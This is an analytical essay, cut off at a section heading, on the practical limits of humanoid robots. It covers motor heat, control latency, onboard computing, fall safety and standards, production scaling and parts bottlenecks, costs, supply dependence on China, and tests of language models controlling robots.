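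Factories are running into this limit. Forberg reports that Renault and its robot supplier Wandercraft found that motors overheat after two to three hours of heavy lifting. One job they have in mind is moving tyres at Renault's plant in Douai, where a worker lifts four a minute at 13 to 15 kilograms each, or over three tonnes an hour. At the air-conditioner maker Arcelik-LG, a robot only had to pick up rubber parts and put them on cardboard, but its longest run ended after 30 minutes because of overheating. Chinese competition teams cool their robots with ice packs, but Renault and Wandercraft don't consider ice packs or active cooling ready for production.

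Overheating can also make a robot fall. In *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (2026), the robot's built-in protection stopped its motors after about 50 metres of running, and the robot fell. The researchers added metal plates to carry heat away from the hips, knees and ankles. They also made the robot slow down when the electronics driving its motors passed 120°C and stop at 127°C, below the 130°C cut-off.

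A robot has to stop when its hottest motor reaches its temperature limit, even if all the others are cool. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (2026) trains walking policies to spread the effort across motors, so that the battery runs out before any single motor gets too hot. Better software can therefore solve part of the overheating problem without new motors.

People also tire, so a robot doesn't need unlimited endurance to replace them. *RAIPAL* (2026) compares a new humanoid arm with a classic formula for how long people can hold a weight, which assumes that they can hold anything below 15% of their maximum strength indefinitely. Over most of the range of loads, the arm lasted longer than the formula predicts for people. The researchers measured its heating at a room temperature of 20°C, and it would overheat sooner in a hot foundry. Still, the result suggests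 that engineers can solve the heat problem with better arms, and the factories' trouble with heat may partly come from low-cost cooling.

### Control loops and delay

A humanoid runs several control loops at once, at different speeds. China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect in April 2027, set minimum rates, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). The robot should correct each joint at least every millisecond and must recalculate its whole-body motion at least every 20 milliseconds. It must also update its readings of its joints and posture at least 200 times a second. E Lei, who is in charge of standards at the Beijing centre that led the drafting on motion control, says that below this rate a humanoid can hardly move.

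A robot on legs must react quickly to keep its balance. If its centre of mass is 1 metre above the ground, then once it starts to topple, its lean grows about 2.7-fold every 320 milliseconds (the square root of height divided by gravity). In 20 milliseconds the lean grows by only 6%, which a small push of the foot can correct. In 400 milliseconds it grows to 3.5 times its original size, and the robot may no longer be able to recover.

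The policy that turns images into hand movements can be slower. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) call ten decisions a second acceptable and 100 high performance, since ordinary cameras take 24 to 60 images a second. But a hand moving at 1 metre a second travels 10 centimetres in 100 milliseconds, so the hand has moved by the time the policy has processed an image.

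Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-HWBench*, timed 18 vision-language-action models on Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, a computer small enough to fit in a robot. These are some of the results, with the distance that such a hand would travel during one calculation:

| Model | Delay | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 77 milliseconds | 8 cm |
| GR00T N1.7 | 119 milliseconds | 12 cm |
| π0.5 as released | 405 milliseconds | 41 cm |
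| π0.5 with faster software | About 56 milliseconds | 6 cm |
| VLA-0 | 6.3 seconds | 6.3 metres |

A model's size hardly predicted its speed. VLA-0 is only slightly bigger than GR00T N1.7, but it generates its movements as 208 pieces of text, one after another, and each piece takes a full pass through the network. Software changes and lower numerical precision alone made π0.5 seven times as fast.

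Because π0.5 outputs 50 movements at a time, the robot never has to stop between calculations, but it is still slow to react. If it takes a new image every 0.5 seconds and needs another 0.4 seconds to process it, a cup that starts to slide just after one image could slide for 0.9 seconds before the robot responds. That delay is acceptable for folding towels but too long for catching the cup.

### What a robot's computer can run

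The Jetson uses 40 to 130 watts. At 130 watts, it would account for more than a quarter of Figure 03's average power use. A desktop graphics card is faster but uses up to 575 watts. Adding one at full power would cut the robot's running time from five hours to a little over two, without counting the effects of its weight and heat.

The Jetson's main weakness is slow memory. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) estimates that one policy would need at least 108 milliseconds on the desktop card and 340 on the Jetson. The Jetson is rated for slightly more calculations per second than the card, but it reads only 273 gigabytes per second from memory, compared with 1,792 for the card, so its processor spends much of the time waiting for data.

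This makes very large models impractical on board. A network with four billion parameters takes up about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the Jetson needs 30 milliseconds to read it once. A network with 100 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, would take 183 milliseconds to read. If the Jetson had to read that network once for every word fragment it produced, a 100-fragment plan would take 18 seconds.

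Developers therefore often split the work between a large model that slowly chooses the next task, such as opening the fridge, and a small one that adjusts the arm's movement many times a second. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) describes a version of this for drones, on an older Jetson. The onboard model can issue a steering command about 20 times a second, but can describe the scene in two sentences only six or seven times a second. If the drone had to finish a description before every command, it could steer only about a third as often. One drawback of the split is that the fast part may act on outdated guidance.

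The slow part can run on a server in the same building or in a distant data centre, which can handle a much larger model without draining the robot's battery. Sending the images takes time. Three uncompressed colour images of 224 by 224 pixels come to 0.45 megabytes, which takes 36 milliseconds over a 100-megabit-per-second link, plus the delay of the network itself. That hardly matters for a decision about which dish to wash next. But wireless connections drop out, and many people won't want pictures of their homes on someone else's server.

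At least a robot's balance control has to stay on board. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an early Digit robot with an external safety controller. The controller was meant to make Digit safer, but it created a new danger because the robot fell over if communication with it failed.

Computing is therefore not a serious obstacle for today's robot policies. It could become one if fast, skilled movements turn out to need much larger models, because a robot making those movements can't wait for a server to respond.

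### Why legged robots fall, and how hard

An object stays upright without help if its centre of mass is above the area its supports enclose. A base with four widely spaced wheels meets this condition even when switched off. A humanoid has only two small feet and relies on motors to hold its knees and hips in position, so it collapses if it loses power.

This undermines the oldest safety measure in robotics, the red button that cuts the power. When someone presses it, a factory arm with brakes stops in place, but a humanoid falls. Digit now has a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to a controlled halt and only then cuts the power, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*.

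Brooks argues that walking humanoids are dangerous partly because of how they balance. When one stumbles, its motors pump in energy to swing the legs back under it. If this works, the legs push the excess energy into the ground within a few hundred milliseconds. If it fails, the fast-moving legs hit whatever is in their way. When a reader asked why the robot couldn't cut its motors as it fell, Brooks replied that the limbs would still be moving, "like an axe falling on you".

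People who have stood beside small humanoid robots tend to feel safe, but Brooks warns them not to expect the same of large ones. If the proportions stay the same, a robot's mass grows with the cube of its height, so a robot twice as tall has eight times the mass. Brooks concludes that it also needs eight times the energy.

The conclusion is too low. Eight is the factor for mass, and for the force needed to produce a given acceleration. Energy is force times distance, and the distances double as well. The energy of a fall is

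E = mgh

where m is the mass, g is gravity and h is the height of the centre of mass. Doubling every length multiplies m by 8 and h by 2, so E rises 16 times, or s⁴. For example, a 10-kilogram robot with its centre of mass at 40 centimetres releases about 39 joules when it falls to the floor. An 80-kilogram robot of the same shape, with its centre of mass at 80 centimetres, releases about 630. Brooks's factor of eight would be right for a swinging leg only if the larger leg moved no faster than the small one.

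The corrected argument is stronger than the original, but engineers don't build large robots by enlarging small ones, and halving the mass with lighter materials would halve the energy. An 80-kilogram person who falls over also releases about 630 joules, and people rarely kill others by falling on them. People are soft, though, and usually try to break their fall. Brooks advises staying at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot, which seems sensible for a machine with metal limbs and no padding.

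Small humanoids may not be safe either. The German research institute Fraunhofer IPA measured collision forces on several robots, including the fairly small Unitree G1, and nearly all results fell in the yellow to red range. Forberg reports that under European norms the G1 may not operate in the mode that protects people by limiting the robot's force.

### Safety standards for robots that balance

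No finished international standard covers humanoids in factories. According to the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't apply to industrial sites.

ISO, the international standards organisation, is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay upright and "could become unstable in the absence of power". In mid-2026 it was a committee draft and still needed a wider vote and final approval. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A later second part will cover how to install such robots for particular jobs.

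China is moving faster. Its new national standards suggest that a humanoid near people should walk no faster than half a metre per second, about half the speed of a stroll. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the industry ministry proposed writing at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, some of them on safety. A speed limit makes collisions less dangerous but does little about falls. If a robot 1.6 metres tall falls over without bending, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second, however slowly it was walking.

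### Agility's case for starting behind fences

Every Digit that Agility had deployed before the fifth generation worked behind physical barriers. The company argues that this is the right place to start, because engineers know who will be in a factory and can train them. The company also learns how the robots fail, and can use that experience to justify moving them to hospital storerooms and the backs of shops, then to public places and eventually to homes. Agility also says that companies whose robots bump into people at public demonstrations haven't made safety a priority. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is sound regardless.

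Digit robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours, which is still too little experience to show how safe they are. Even if none had done anything dangerous in that time, the true rate could still be as high as one dangerous event every 22,000 hours, or about one every 11 years for someone who works beside a robot full-time. Those hours also came from older robots behind barriers, so they show little about how Digit 5 will behave around people.

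Fences take up a lot of floor space, too. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, says nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own 10-by-20 enclosure. If he means feet, the enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 square metres. Fences also weaken the case for giving robots a human shape. Brooks asks why anyone would use a humanoid in a space without people, where a special-purpose machine could do the job.

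Digit 5 is Agility's attempt to build a robot that can work without barriers around it. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the robot uses cameras and other sensors to detect people, and that it avoids them, stops or sits down. Sitting is a good way to reduce the danger of falling, because a robot already on the floor can't fall over. Before the launch, Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, said in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that the company had solved the problem of working safely near people. Her claim was premature, because the robot still has to detect a person in time and can still trip while someone is close.

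Stopping also reduces working time. If ten people an hour walk past and the robot pauses for 30 seconds each time, it loses 8% of its day, more than the 5% that Siemens' 95% target allows for all causes together. Engineers from Porsche said in Stuttgart that a cautious safety monitor keeps stopping the robot, but a permissive one may let it get into a state from which it can't recover. They also said that every new task or environment needs a new safety case. This could seriously hold back a machine whose main attraction is that it can switch tasks.

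### Legs and human shape, or wheels and special machines

The best argument for humanoids is still their makers' first one, that stairs, door handles, shelves and tools already suit a human body. Figure's chief executive says the choice is between millions of kinds of robot and one humanoid that can do millions of tasks. One design would be cheaper to make in large numbers, and what one robot learned would carry over directly to the others. Videos of people would also be easier to use as training data.

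In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), the roboticist Joydeep Biswas pointed out that this argument assumes working humanoids, which don't exist yet. For simple jobs such as moving a block, a wheeled base is stable and its planner has fewer joints to account for. A walking robot also has to control forces, speeds and accelerations across its whole body. Sabine Hauert, another roboticist, suggested getting general ability from many specialised robots working together. A dishwasher and a robot vacuum cleaner already do this to a small extent.

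Siemens applies a test that rules out most proposals for humanoids. The job has to be economically important and repeatable, in reasonably predictable surroundings. A fixed arm is better if the robot doesn't need to move around, and a wheeled base with one to three arms is better if it does but can manage without legs. Arcelik-LG came to a similar view after its trials. Because its factory floors are flat, it now favours human-like arms on a wheeled base that can raise and lower them.

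Mounting arms at human height on a wheeled base keeps most of the advantages of the human shape. The arms can use human tools and learn from videos of people, whether the robot has legs or wheels. A wide wheeled base uses no power to stay upright, doesn't collapse in an emergency stop, and can be deployed before ISO 25785-1 is finished. The case for wheels is therefore much stronger in factories and warehouses, and useful robots could arrive there before anyone has made walking safe. The case for legs is strongest in homes with stairs, but Honda could never rule out a fall with ASIMO, and ISO's draft doesn't cover homes.

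## How fast robots could be built

Even with perfect software, factories would still have to build the robots. They made about 16,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible.

### Current production

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
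|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If these trends continued, there would be about 75 million humanoids by 2031, but Denain and Rivière don't trust that figure because doubling output is much easier from a few hundred robots than from 500,000. Also, most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity, so current demand shows little about how many factory owners would buy for work. The trend for four-legged robots is a better guide because customers already use them to inspect and guard sites.

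Humanoid output has kept growing quickly since then. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026. Makers shipped another 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the year's total to over 38,000, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times the 2025 figure. At that rate, shipments double about every seven months.

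But the reasons for buying them have changed less. In the first half of the year, over 60% went to entertainment, research and data collection. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, together about 4,000 robots. Most of the third quarter's growth came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops.

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots are being shipped. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports one count of 19,100 worldwide and another of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). These differences hardly affect a forecast for 2030, because at the current pace output grows from 19,100 to 30,000 in less than five months.

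### What wartime production suggests

To estimate what a surge in demand would do, Denain and Rivière looked at earlier surges, mostly in wartime. They compared how much output grew per year before and after each one:

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 1.7 |
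| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65 times | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7 times | 1.7 |

They took a range of multipliers, 1.4 to 2.2, from the most comparable cases. Four-legged robots, for example, double every ten months, which is a growth factor of 2.3 a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.2 to 5.1 a year, which would shorten the doubling time to between five and eight months.

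For humanoids, they first assumed that growth slows to a doubling every nine months, which multiplies output by 2.5 each year, and that output is about 200,000 robots a year when the surge begins. Three years of accelerated growth would then raise output to roughly 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

The top of that range is hard to believe. It requires output to grow about 5.5-fold a year for three years, and nothing in the table grew that fast, not even synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing and had wartime government funding. The method multiplies an already unusual growth rate by an acceleration taken mostly from industries that grew much more slowly. However, a machine that could do most manual work would be worth far more to its buyers than a new kind of drone, so manufacturers might invest more in making it.

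### The parts that would run out first

Most of a robot's parts are plentiful. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are reducers, precision gears that lower a motor's speed to give the joint more turning force.

Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each part by the number that a fairly basic humanoid needs. Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers, which suit joints that carry a lot of weight, such as those in the thighs. At six per robot, that is enough for

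3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

| Part | World output per year | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 3 million | 500,000 humanoids |
| Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows | 2 million | 500,000 humanoids |
| Strain wave reducers, common in wrists and fingers | 12 million | 1 million humanoids |
| Torque sensors | – | 1.25 million humanoids |
| Planetary roller screws | – | 1.5 million humanoids |
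| Servo motors | – | 4.5 million humanoids |

These limits assume that humanoid makers get every reducer in the world. If makers of industrial arms and other machines kept half, the limit would be 250,000. In 2026 humanoids probably needed about a tenth of the planetary reducers, so there is no shortage yet. At the current rate of growth, they would need all of today's output in 2028.

More dexterous hands would lower the limit. The humanoid in the calculation has 12 strain wave reducers. The study lists roughly 50 actuators per hand for Tesla's Optimus, though that may be the total for both hands. If it is the total, and each actuator needs its own strain wave reducer, the robot would need 62 of them instead of 12, and the world's 12 million would be enough for only about 194,000 robots. The gears for fingers are also much smaller than those for wrists, so existing suppliers may not be able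 to make them in large numbers.

Making a lot of robots soon trades off against making robots dexterous enough to button a shirt. This trade-off matters less for the first buyers, since robots with grippers can do most warehouse work and light manufacturing.

Reducer output can also grow. The gears have to be accurate to micrometres, but making them doesn't require the clean rooms that chip factories need. Chinese firms are also investing heavily and accepting low margins. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand. If demand does surge, they think output could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

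### Building the factories

Tesla began trial production of cars in Shanghai eight months after breaking ground. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take six to nine months if cost were not a constraint, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more. Western companies can save time by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months in the United States.

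Denain and Rivière estimate that companies would need about 110 million square feet of factory to make 10 million humanoids a year, or some 20 plants on the scale of Tesla's in Texas. They base this on RoboFab, Agility's factory in Oregon, which has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assumed it would manage 60% of that target, which is close to what car plants achieve for their size. But RoboFab currently makes 150 to 500 robots a year. At 500 a year, 10 million humanoids would take 1.4 billion square feet. Lack of orders probably explains much of the difference, though nobody will know until a humanoid factory has run at full capacity.

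Assembly may need less equipment than the comparison with cars suggests. *I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever* (Josef Chen, 2026) describes people winding copper wire onto motors with old-fashioned machines. According to Unitree's prospectus, the company made almost 32,000 robots in 2025, most of them robot dogs, and all its machinery was worth about $1.7 million at the end of that year, or about $50 per robot. A company that assembles by hand can expand largely by hiring, so long waits are more likely at its parts suppliers.

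### The range for 2030

After taking parts and factories into account, Denain and Rivière settled on lower figures than the wartime comparison gave:

| Humanoids per year at the end of 2030 | How likely, given a surge at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if reducer output grows very fast and several rounds of factories finish on time |
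| Over 15 million | Only if things go unusually well, and probably only with simple hands |

Companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves about two years of fast growth. The range also assumes that people run the factories with little help from robots or smarter-than-human AI. The surge is still the biggest assumption. If robots don't become good at most manual work until 2032, the timetable shifts later, although factories would start from a higher level of output.

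Analysts who don't assume a surge expect far fewer. IDC (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2030. Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 in China alone, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Gunn (2026) reports that JPMorgan expects American factories to make 300,000 to 400,000. The two banks' figures add up to at least 746,000, well above IDC's worldwide forecast.

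Even the surge would replace very little human labour at first. Suppose again that two billion people do manual work, and that each robot works more slowly than a person but for longer hours, so that it does as much in a day as one person does in a shift. Ten million robots would then do the work of 0.5% of the world's manual workers. If factories kept making 10 million a year and each robot lasted ten years, the number in use would level off at 100 million, enough to do the work of 5% of those workers. There is about one humanoid shipped in 2026 for every 37,000 manual workers, and most of those humanoids don't do manual work.

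### Announced capacity and actual output

Companies often announce how many robots a factory could make, and headlines tend to treat this as how many it will make.

| Factory | Announced capacity per year | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| Agility's RoboFab | 10,000 | 150 to 500 a year |
| UBTech's plant in China | 10,000 | About 1,000 in the first half of 2026, for the whole company |
| Tesla's line in Fremont | 1 million | Several hundred a week in August 2026 |

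The UBTech plant can supposedly finish a humanoid every ten minutes, according to TechRadar's *UBTech reveals world-first robot factory*. At that speed, making 10,000 would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of single shifts. UBTech's management now expects to ship 5,000 of its Walker S robots in 2026, up from 2,000–3,000 but still only half the plant's supposed capacity.

Tesla is the best test of how fast a car maker can switch to building robots. It stopped making the Model S and Model X in early May 2026. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that by August it was building several hundred Optimus robots a week, up from a few dozen in the second quarter. At 300 a week, Tesla would make 15,600 a year, about as many humanoids as the whole world made in 2025. Tesla keeps most of these robots for testing and data collection,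 so shipment counts may leave them out.

Tesla was building hundreds of robots a week about three months after it stopped making the two cars, which is faster than the study's six to ten months for converting a car plant. But Musk expects reaching full output to take much longer. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that he said in October that most of the million-a-year line was installed, but that it would need at least another year to reach its full rate of about 20,000 a week.

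The delay has mostly the causes the study would predict. According to 易's *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (2026), an Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk expects the slowest supplier to limit how fast the robots are built. Some suppliers that made good prototype parts have had trouble making them in volume. The hands are the worst problem. 财联社's *特斯拉Optimus新消息* (2026) reports that workers still fit more than 100 screws and other small parts into each hand and forearm, and that the assembly machines can't always keep these parts aligned. Tesla is also still changing the design, which makes it risky to automate the work.

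### How far prices could fall

The writer Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, put the cost of a humanoid at about $100,000 with 10,000 made a year, and assumed that it would fall by 20% each time production doubled, as solar panels did. As a formula,

C = C₀ × 0.8^d

where C₀ is the cost today and d is the number of doublings. Getting from 10,000 robots a year to 10 million takes about ten doublings, and 0.8^10 is 0.107, so the cost would fall to about $10,700.

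The result depends heavily on the 20% figure. Todd mentions that other industries have managed from 5% to 40%. At 5%, the robot would still cost about $60,000 after ten doublings. At 40%, it would cost $600, which is probably less than the cost of its materials.

The starting figure is already out of date for simple humanoids. AgiBot, the largest maker, had revenue of about $300 million in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). It shipped 9,700 humanoids in that time, so it can't have averaged more than about $31,000 in revenue per humanoid, even if it sold nothing else. Robot dogs are even cheaper. Chinese makers undercut Boston Dynamics by over 90%, and the cheapest models now cost about $1,600.

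Many of today's cheap humanoids are small and have simple hands. A full-size robot with durable fingers and touch sensors needs more expensive parts, and few makers have built enough of them for the cost to fall. Price is unlikely to hold back robots that can do useful work, but today's low prices don't mean those robots will be cheap at first.

### Dependence on China

Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Estimates of their share in 2025 range from 85% (Barclays, reported by Fortune, 2026) to 95% (IDC). American makers such as Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred at most that year.

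American robots also depend on Chinese parts. Tesla develops most of its own technology but buys motors and precision gears from outside suppliers, and many of the world's humanoid motors, sensors and joint parts come from China. If American factories made the 400,000 humanoids that JPMorgan considers possible in 2030, and each needed six planetary reducers, they would use 2.4 million reducers, or 80% of what the world makes now.

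Magnet supply could also limit production. Compact, powerful motors generally use rare-earth magnets, and China makes about 90% of them. Musk told investors in April 2025 that Chinese export controls on these magnets had affected Optimus.

China's lead makes a fast increase in world robot output more likely, because parts makers and robot makers there are often in the same cities and can change a design together in days. But robots could take longer to become common in America and Europe if a trade dispute cut off reducers or magnets from China. Western makers would then have to build their own supply chain, starting with factories that take two years to finish.

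### Robots that build robots

All these estimates assume that people build the robots. If robots built robots, each new one could help build more, and output might grow much faster.

Unitree has a popular video of a humanoid doing assembly in its own factory, and calls it "an actual deployment". But as Chen points out, Unitree's prospectus describes the same project as a pilot and says that assembly is mainly manual. Automating assembly also wouldn't achieve much on its own. Labour was 8% of what Unitree spent on making its robots in 2025, and parts were most of the rest. If robots did all of that labour for free, the same money would build only 9% more robots. Unitree expects a new motor production line to cut the labour in each motor by more than half, but to cut the cost of one robot model by only 1.7%.

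Replacing labour with robots would save more in the United States. Chen estimates that at American wages, Unitree's robots would cost about 50% more to make than they do now, and labour would be about 40% of that higher cost. If robots did all of that work, an American factory could make them for slightly less than Unitree's current cost, provided it paid the same for parts.

For growth to speed up a lot, robots would have to make the parts too, and then the machines that make the parts, the factories and the raw materials. If robots do a share s of all this work, the same number of people can produce

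1 ÷ (1 − s)

times as many robots.

| Share of the work done by robots | Output from the same number of people |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Automation raises output most when robots take over the last of the work. Going from 98% to 99% of the work doubles output, just as going from zero to 50% does. If robots took over half of the work during the next three years, they would add only about 26% a year to output growth. If they later went from 90% to 99% in three years, output would more than double every year. A few hard jobs that only people can do, such as repairing a jammed machine, could therefore hold back growth long after robots have taken over most of the work.

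*The industrial explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes three stages in which AI might expand industrial production. In the first, AI would direct human workers, which Forethought argues could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots would replace the workers, and robot factories could reproduce themselves about once a year using today's physical technology. The third would use very small machines.

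Humanoid output is already more than doubling each year. The claim of a one-year doubling is still striking because it covers everything needed to make robots, including the mines and power stations, and because growth could continue at a scale where it would normally slow down. Starting from 10 million robots, doubling every year would produce a billion in less than seven years. But the one-year figure also assumes that AI has already automated all mental work. Tesla's eight months in Shanghai don't show that it is realistic, because Tesla could buy steel and machine tools from an existing industrial economy, while a self-reproducing economy would also have to make them.

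Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* objects that working technology still takes years to spread. Waymo's cars can drive themselves, but the company has to build more of them and get permission to run them in each new place, and humanoids aren't close to that stage. This is a good reason to expect the early years to be slow, but a weaker one for the later years, because robots could shorten construction times, though not the wait for permits.

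At the other extreme, a commenter on *Once robots can do physical jobs* guessed that factories would be making a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The commenter notes that SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, although both face the same physical limits. To reach a billion, production would have to grow nearly 20,000-fold from its 2026 level in a single year, while the fastest-growing wartime industry in Denain and Rivière's table grew less than fivefold. The gap between the two rocket companies is good evidence that management matters, but it doesn't come close to supporting growth of thousands of times.

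## Whether stronger general AI would bring robots sooner

A billion humanoids would be of little use without software that can do the work. Many people expect general AI to provide that software, because general AI has advanced much faster than robotics. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) describes "incredible progress" over the past year in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity.

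Stronger general AI could help robots in three ways. A language model could plan a robot's work or control its movements. It could write the control code, training rewards and simulations that robots need. Or it could do much of the robotics research itself.

### Language models that control robots

Language models were first used in robotics as planners. In 2022, Google's SayCan used one to break chores into steps, such as getting a rag and then going to the spill. Other software had to produce the movements, and doing so turned out to be the bigger obstacle, according to *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026). Some companies still divide the work this way. Rivière and Denain report that Figure has connected OpenAI's models to its robots, and that Musk expects the chatbot Grok to coordinate Tesla's Optimus robots.

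Brooks has never thought this would help much. "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way," he says in an article by Samuel Greengard, quoted in the forum post *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* He would be wrong if a language model could produce a robot's movements as well as plan its tasks, but good planning alone doesn't refute him, because planning wasn't the hard part.

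In July 2026, language models still looked far from being able to control robots directly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) let several of them directly control a simulated arm in a kitchen, and the best completed 5.5% of its attempts. No model could make a simulated humanoid stand up. Controlling a legged robot's joints directly takes about 83 commands a second, while the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

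OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months later. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded more than 95% of the time on several simulated benchmarks, some from the same family as the kitchen tasks. It had a lot of help, since it studied recorded demonstrations beforehand, wrote itself notes and code, and could take up to ten times the usual number of steps. But nobody had trained it on those tasks, and its success shocked many roboticists.

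### The humanoid test of November 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models had less help. They controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model ran as a coding agent, which could write and run programs as it worked. It got five practice attempts at each task and could keep only its notes and code from them. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new room with different lighting, layout and details.

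The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 43.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Play a given melody on a toy piano | GPT-6.2 Astra: 10 of 10 |
| Add a number on an abacus | GPT-6.2 Astra: 10 of 10 |
| Fit a part onto a cart on a conveyor | GPT-6.2 Astra: 10 of 10 |
| Walk to a goal without moving any packages | Every model, every time |
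| Play a checkmate, carry a box to a shelf, pour water through a coffee dripper, water plants | GPT-6.2 Astra: between 16 and 21 of 40 in all |
| Put a dish in the dishwasher rack | All models together: 5 of 90 |
| Put the laundry in the washing machine | No model got a single item in |

GPT-6.2 Astra got about two thirds of its successes from four tasks. The piano and abacus tasks mostly require working out an answer and then pushing something small and rigid that stays in place, while dishes and laundry require a good grip on something thin or soft. Language models seem to have the same trouble with gripping as other robot policies, even though they learned very differently.

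A simulation also leaves out much of what makes real robots difficult to control. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports tests of GPT-6 Astra on eight real robots, without demonstrations. The model moved rigid objects successfully in 17 of 18 attempts but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. On a real Unitree G1, it spent about 90% of each run computing its next move, and a single manipulation attempt took over an hour. Even if the computing took no time, the attempt would still take at least six minutes.

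Most simulators pause while the model computes, but the same researchers built a simulated kitchen that kept running. GPT-6 Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but by the time it did, the egg had charred. In a simulator, a robot can also fail and try again without physical consequences. On the real robots, a hard knock against the table could trigger a safety stop that ended the attempt, and an overheated joint cut short both attempts at collecting flowers. Simulation will therefore overstate how well a model can control a real robot if the model relies on repeated attempts.

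Still, results on real robots are improving quickly. The company XDOF tests models on two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. But GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, a test based on jobs such as making milk tea and running a till, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

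Cost is another problem. On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model finishes one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, according to *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by Playground, which runs a leaderboard for robot policies. Playground calculates that if the pace since September continues for a year, the best model will finish nine in ten, and each success will take 3 minutes and $12 of computing. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish only about a quarter. The faster trend covers three months and depends heavily on two models released eight days apart, so it is weak evidence about next year. Even if it held, $12 for 3 minutes is $240 an hour, far more than most manual workers earn, so computing would also have to get much cheaper.

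### How much of the improvement is general

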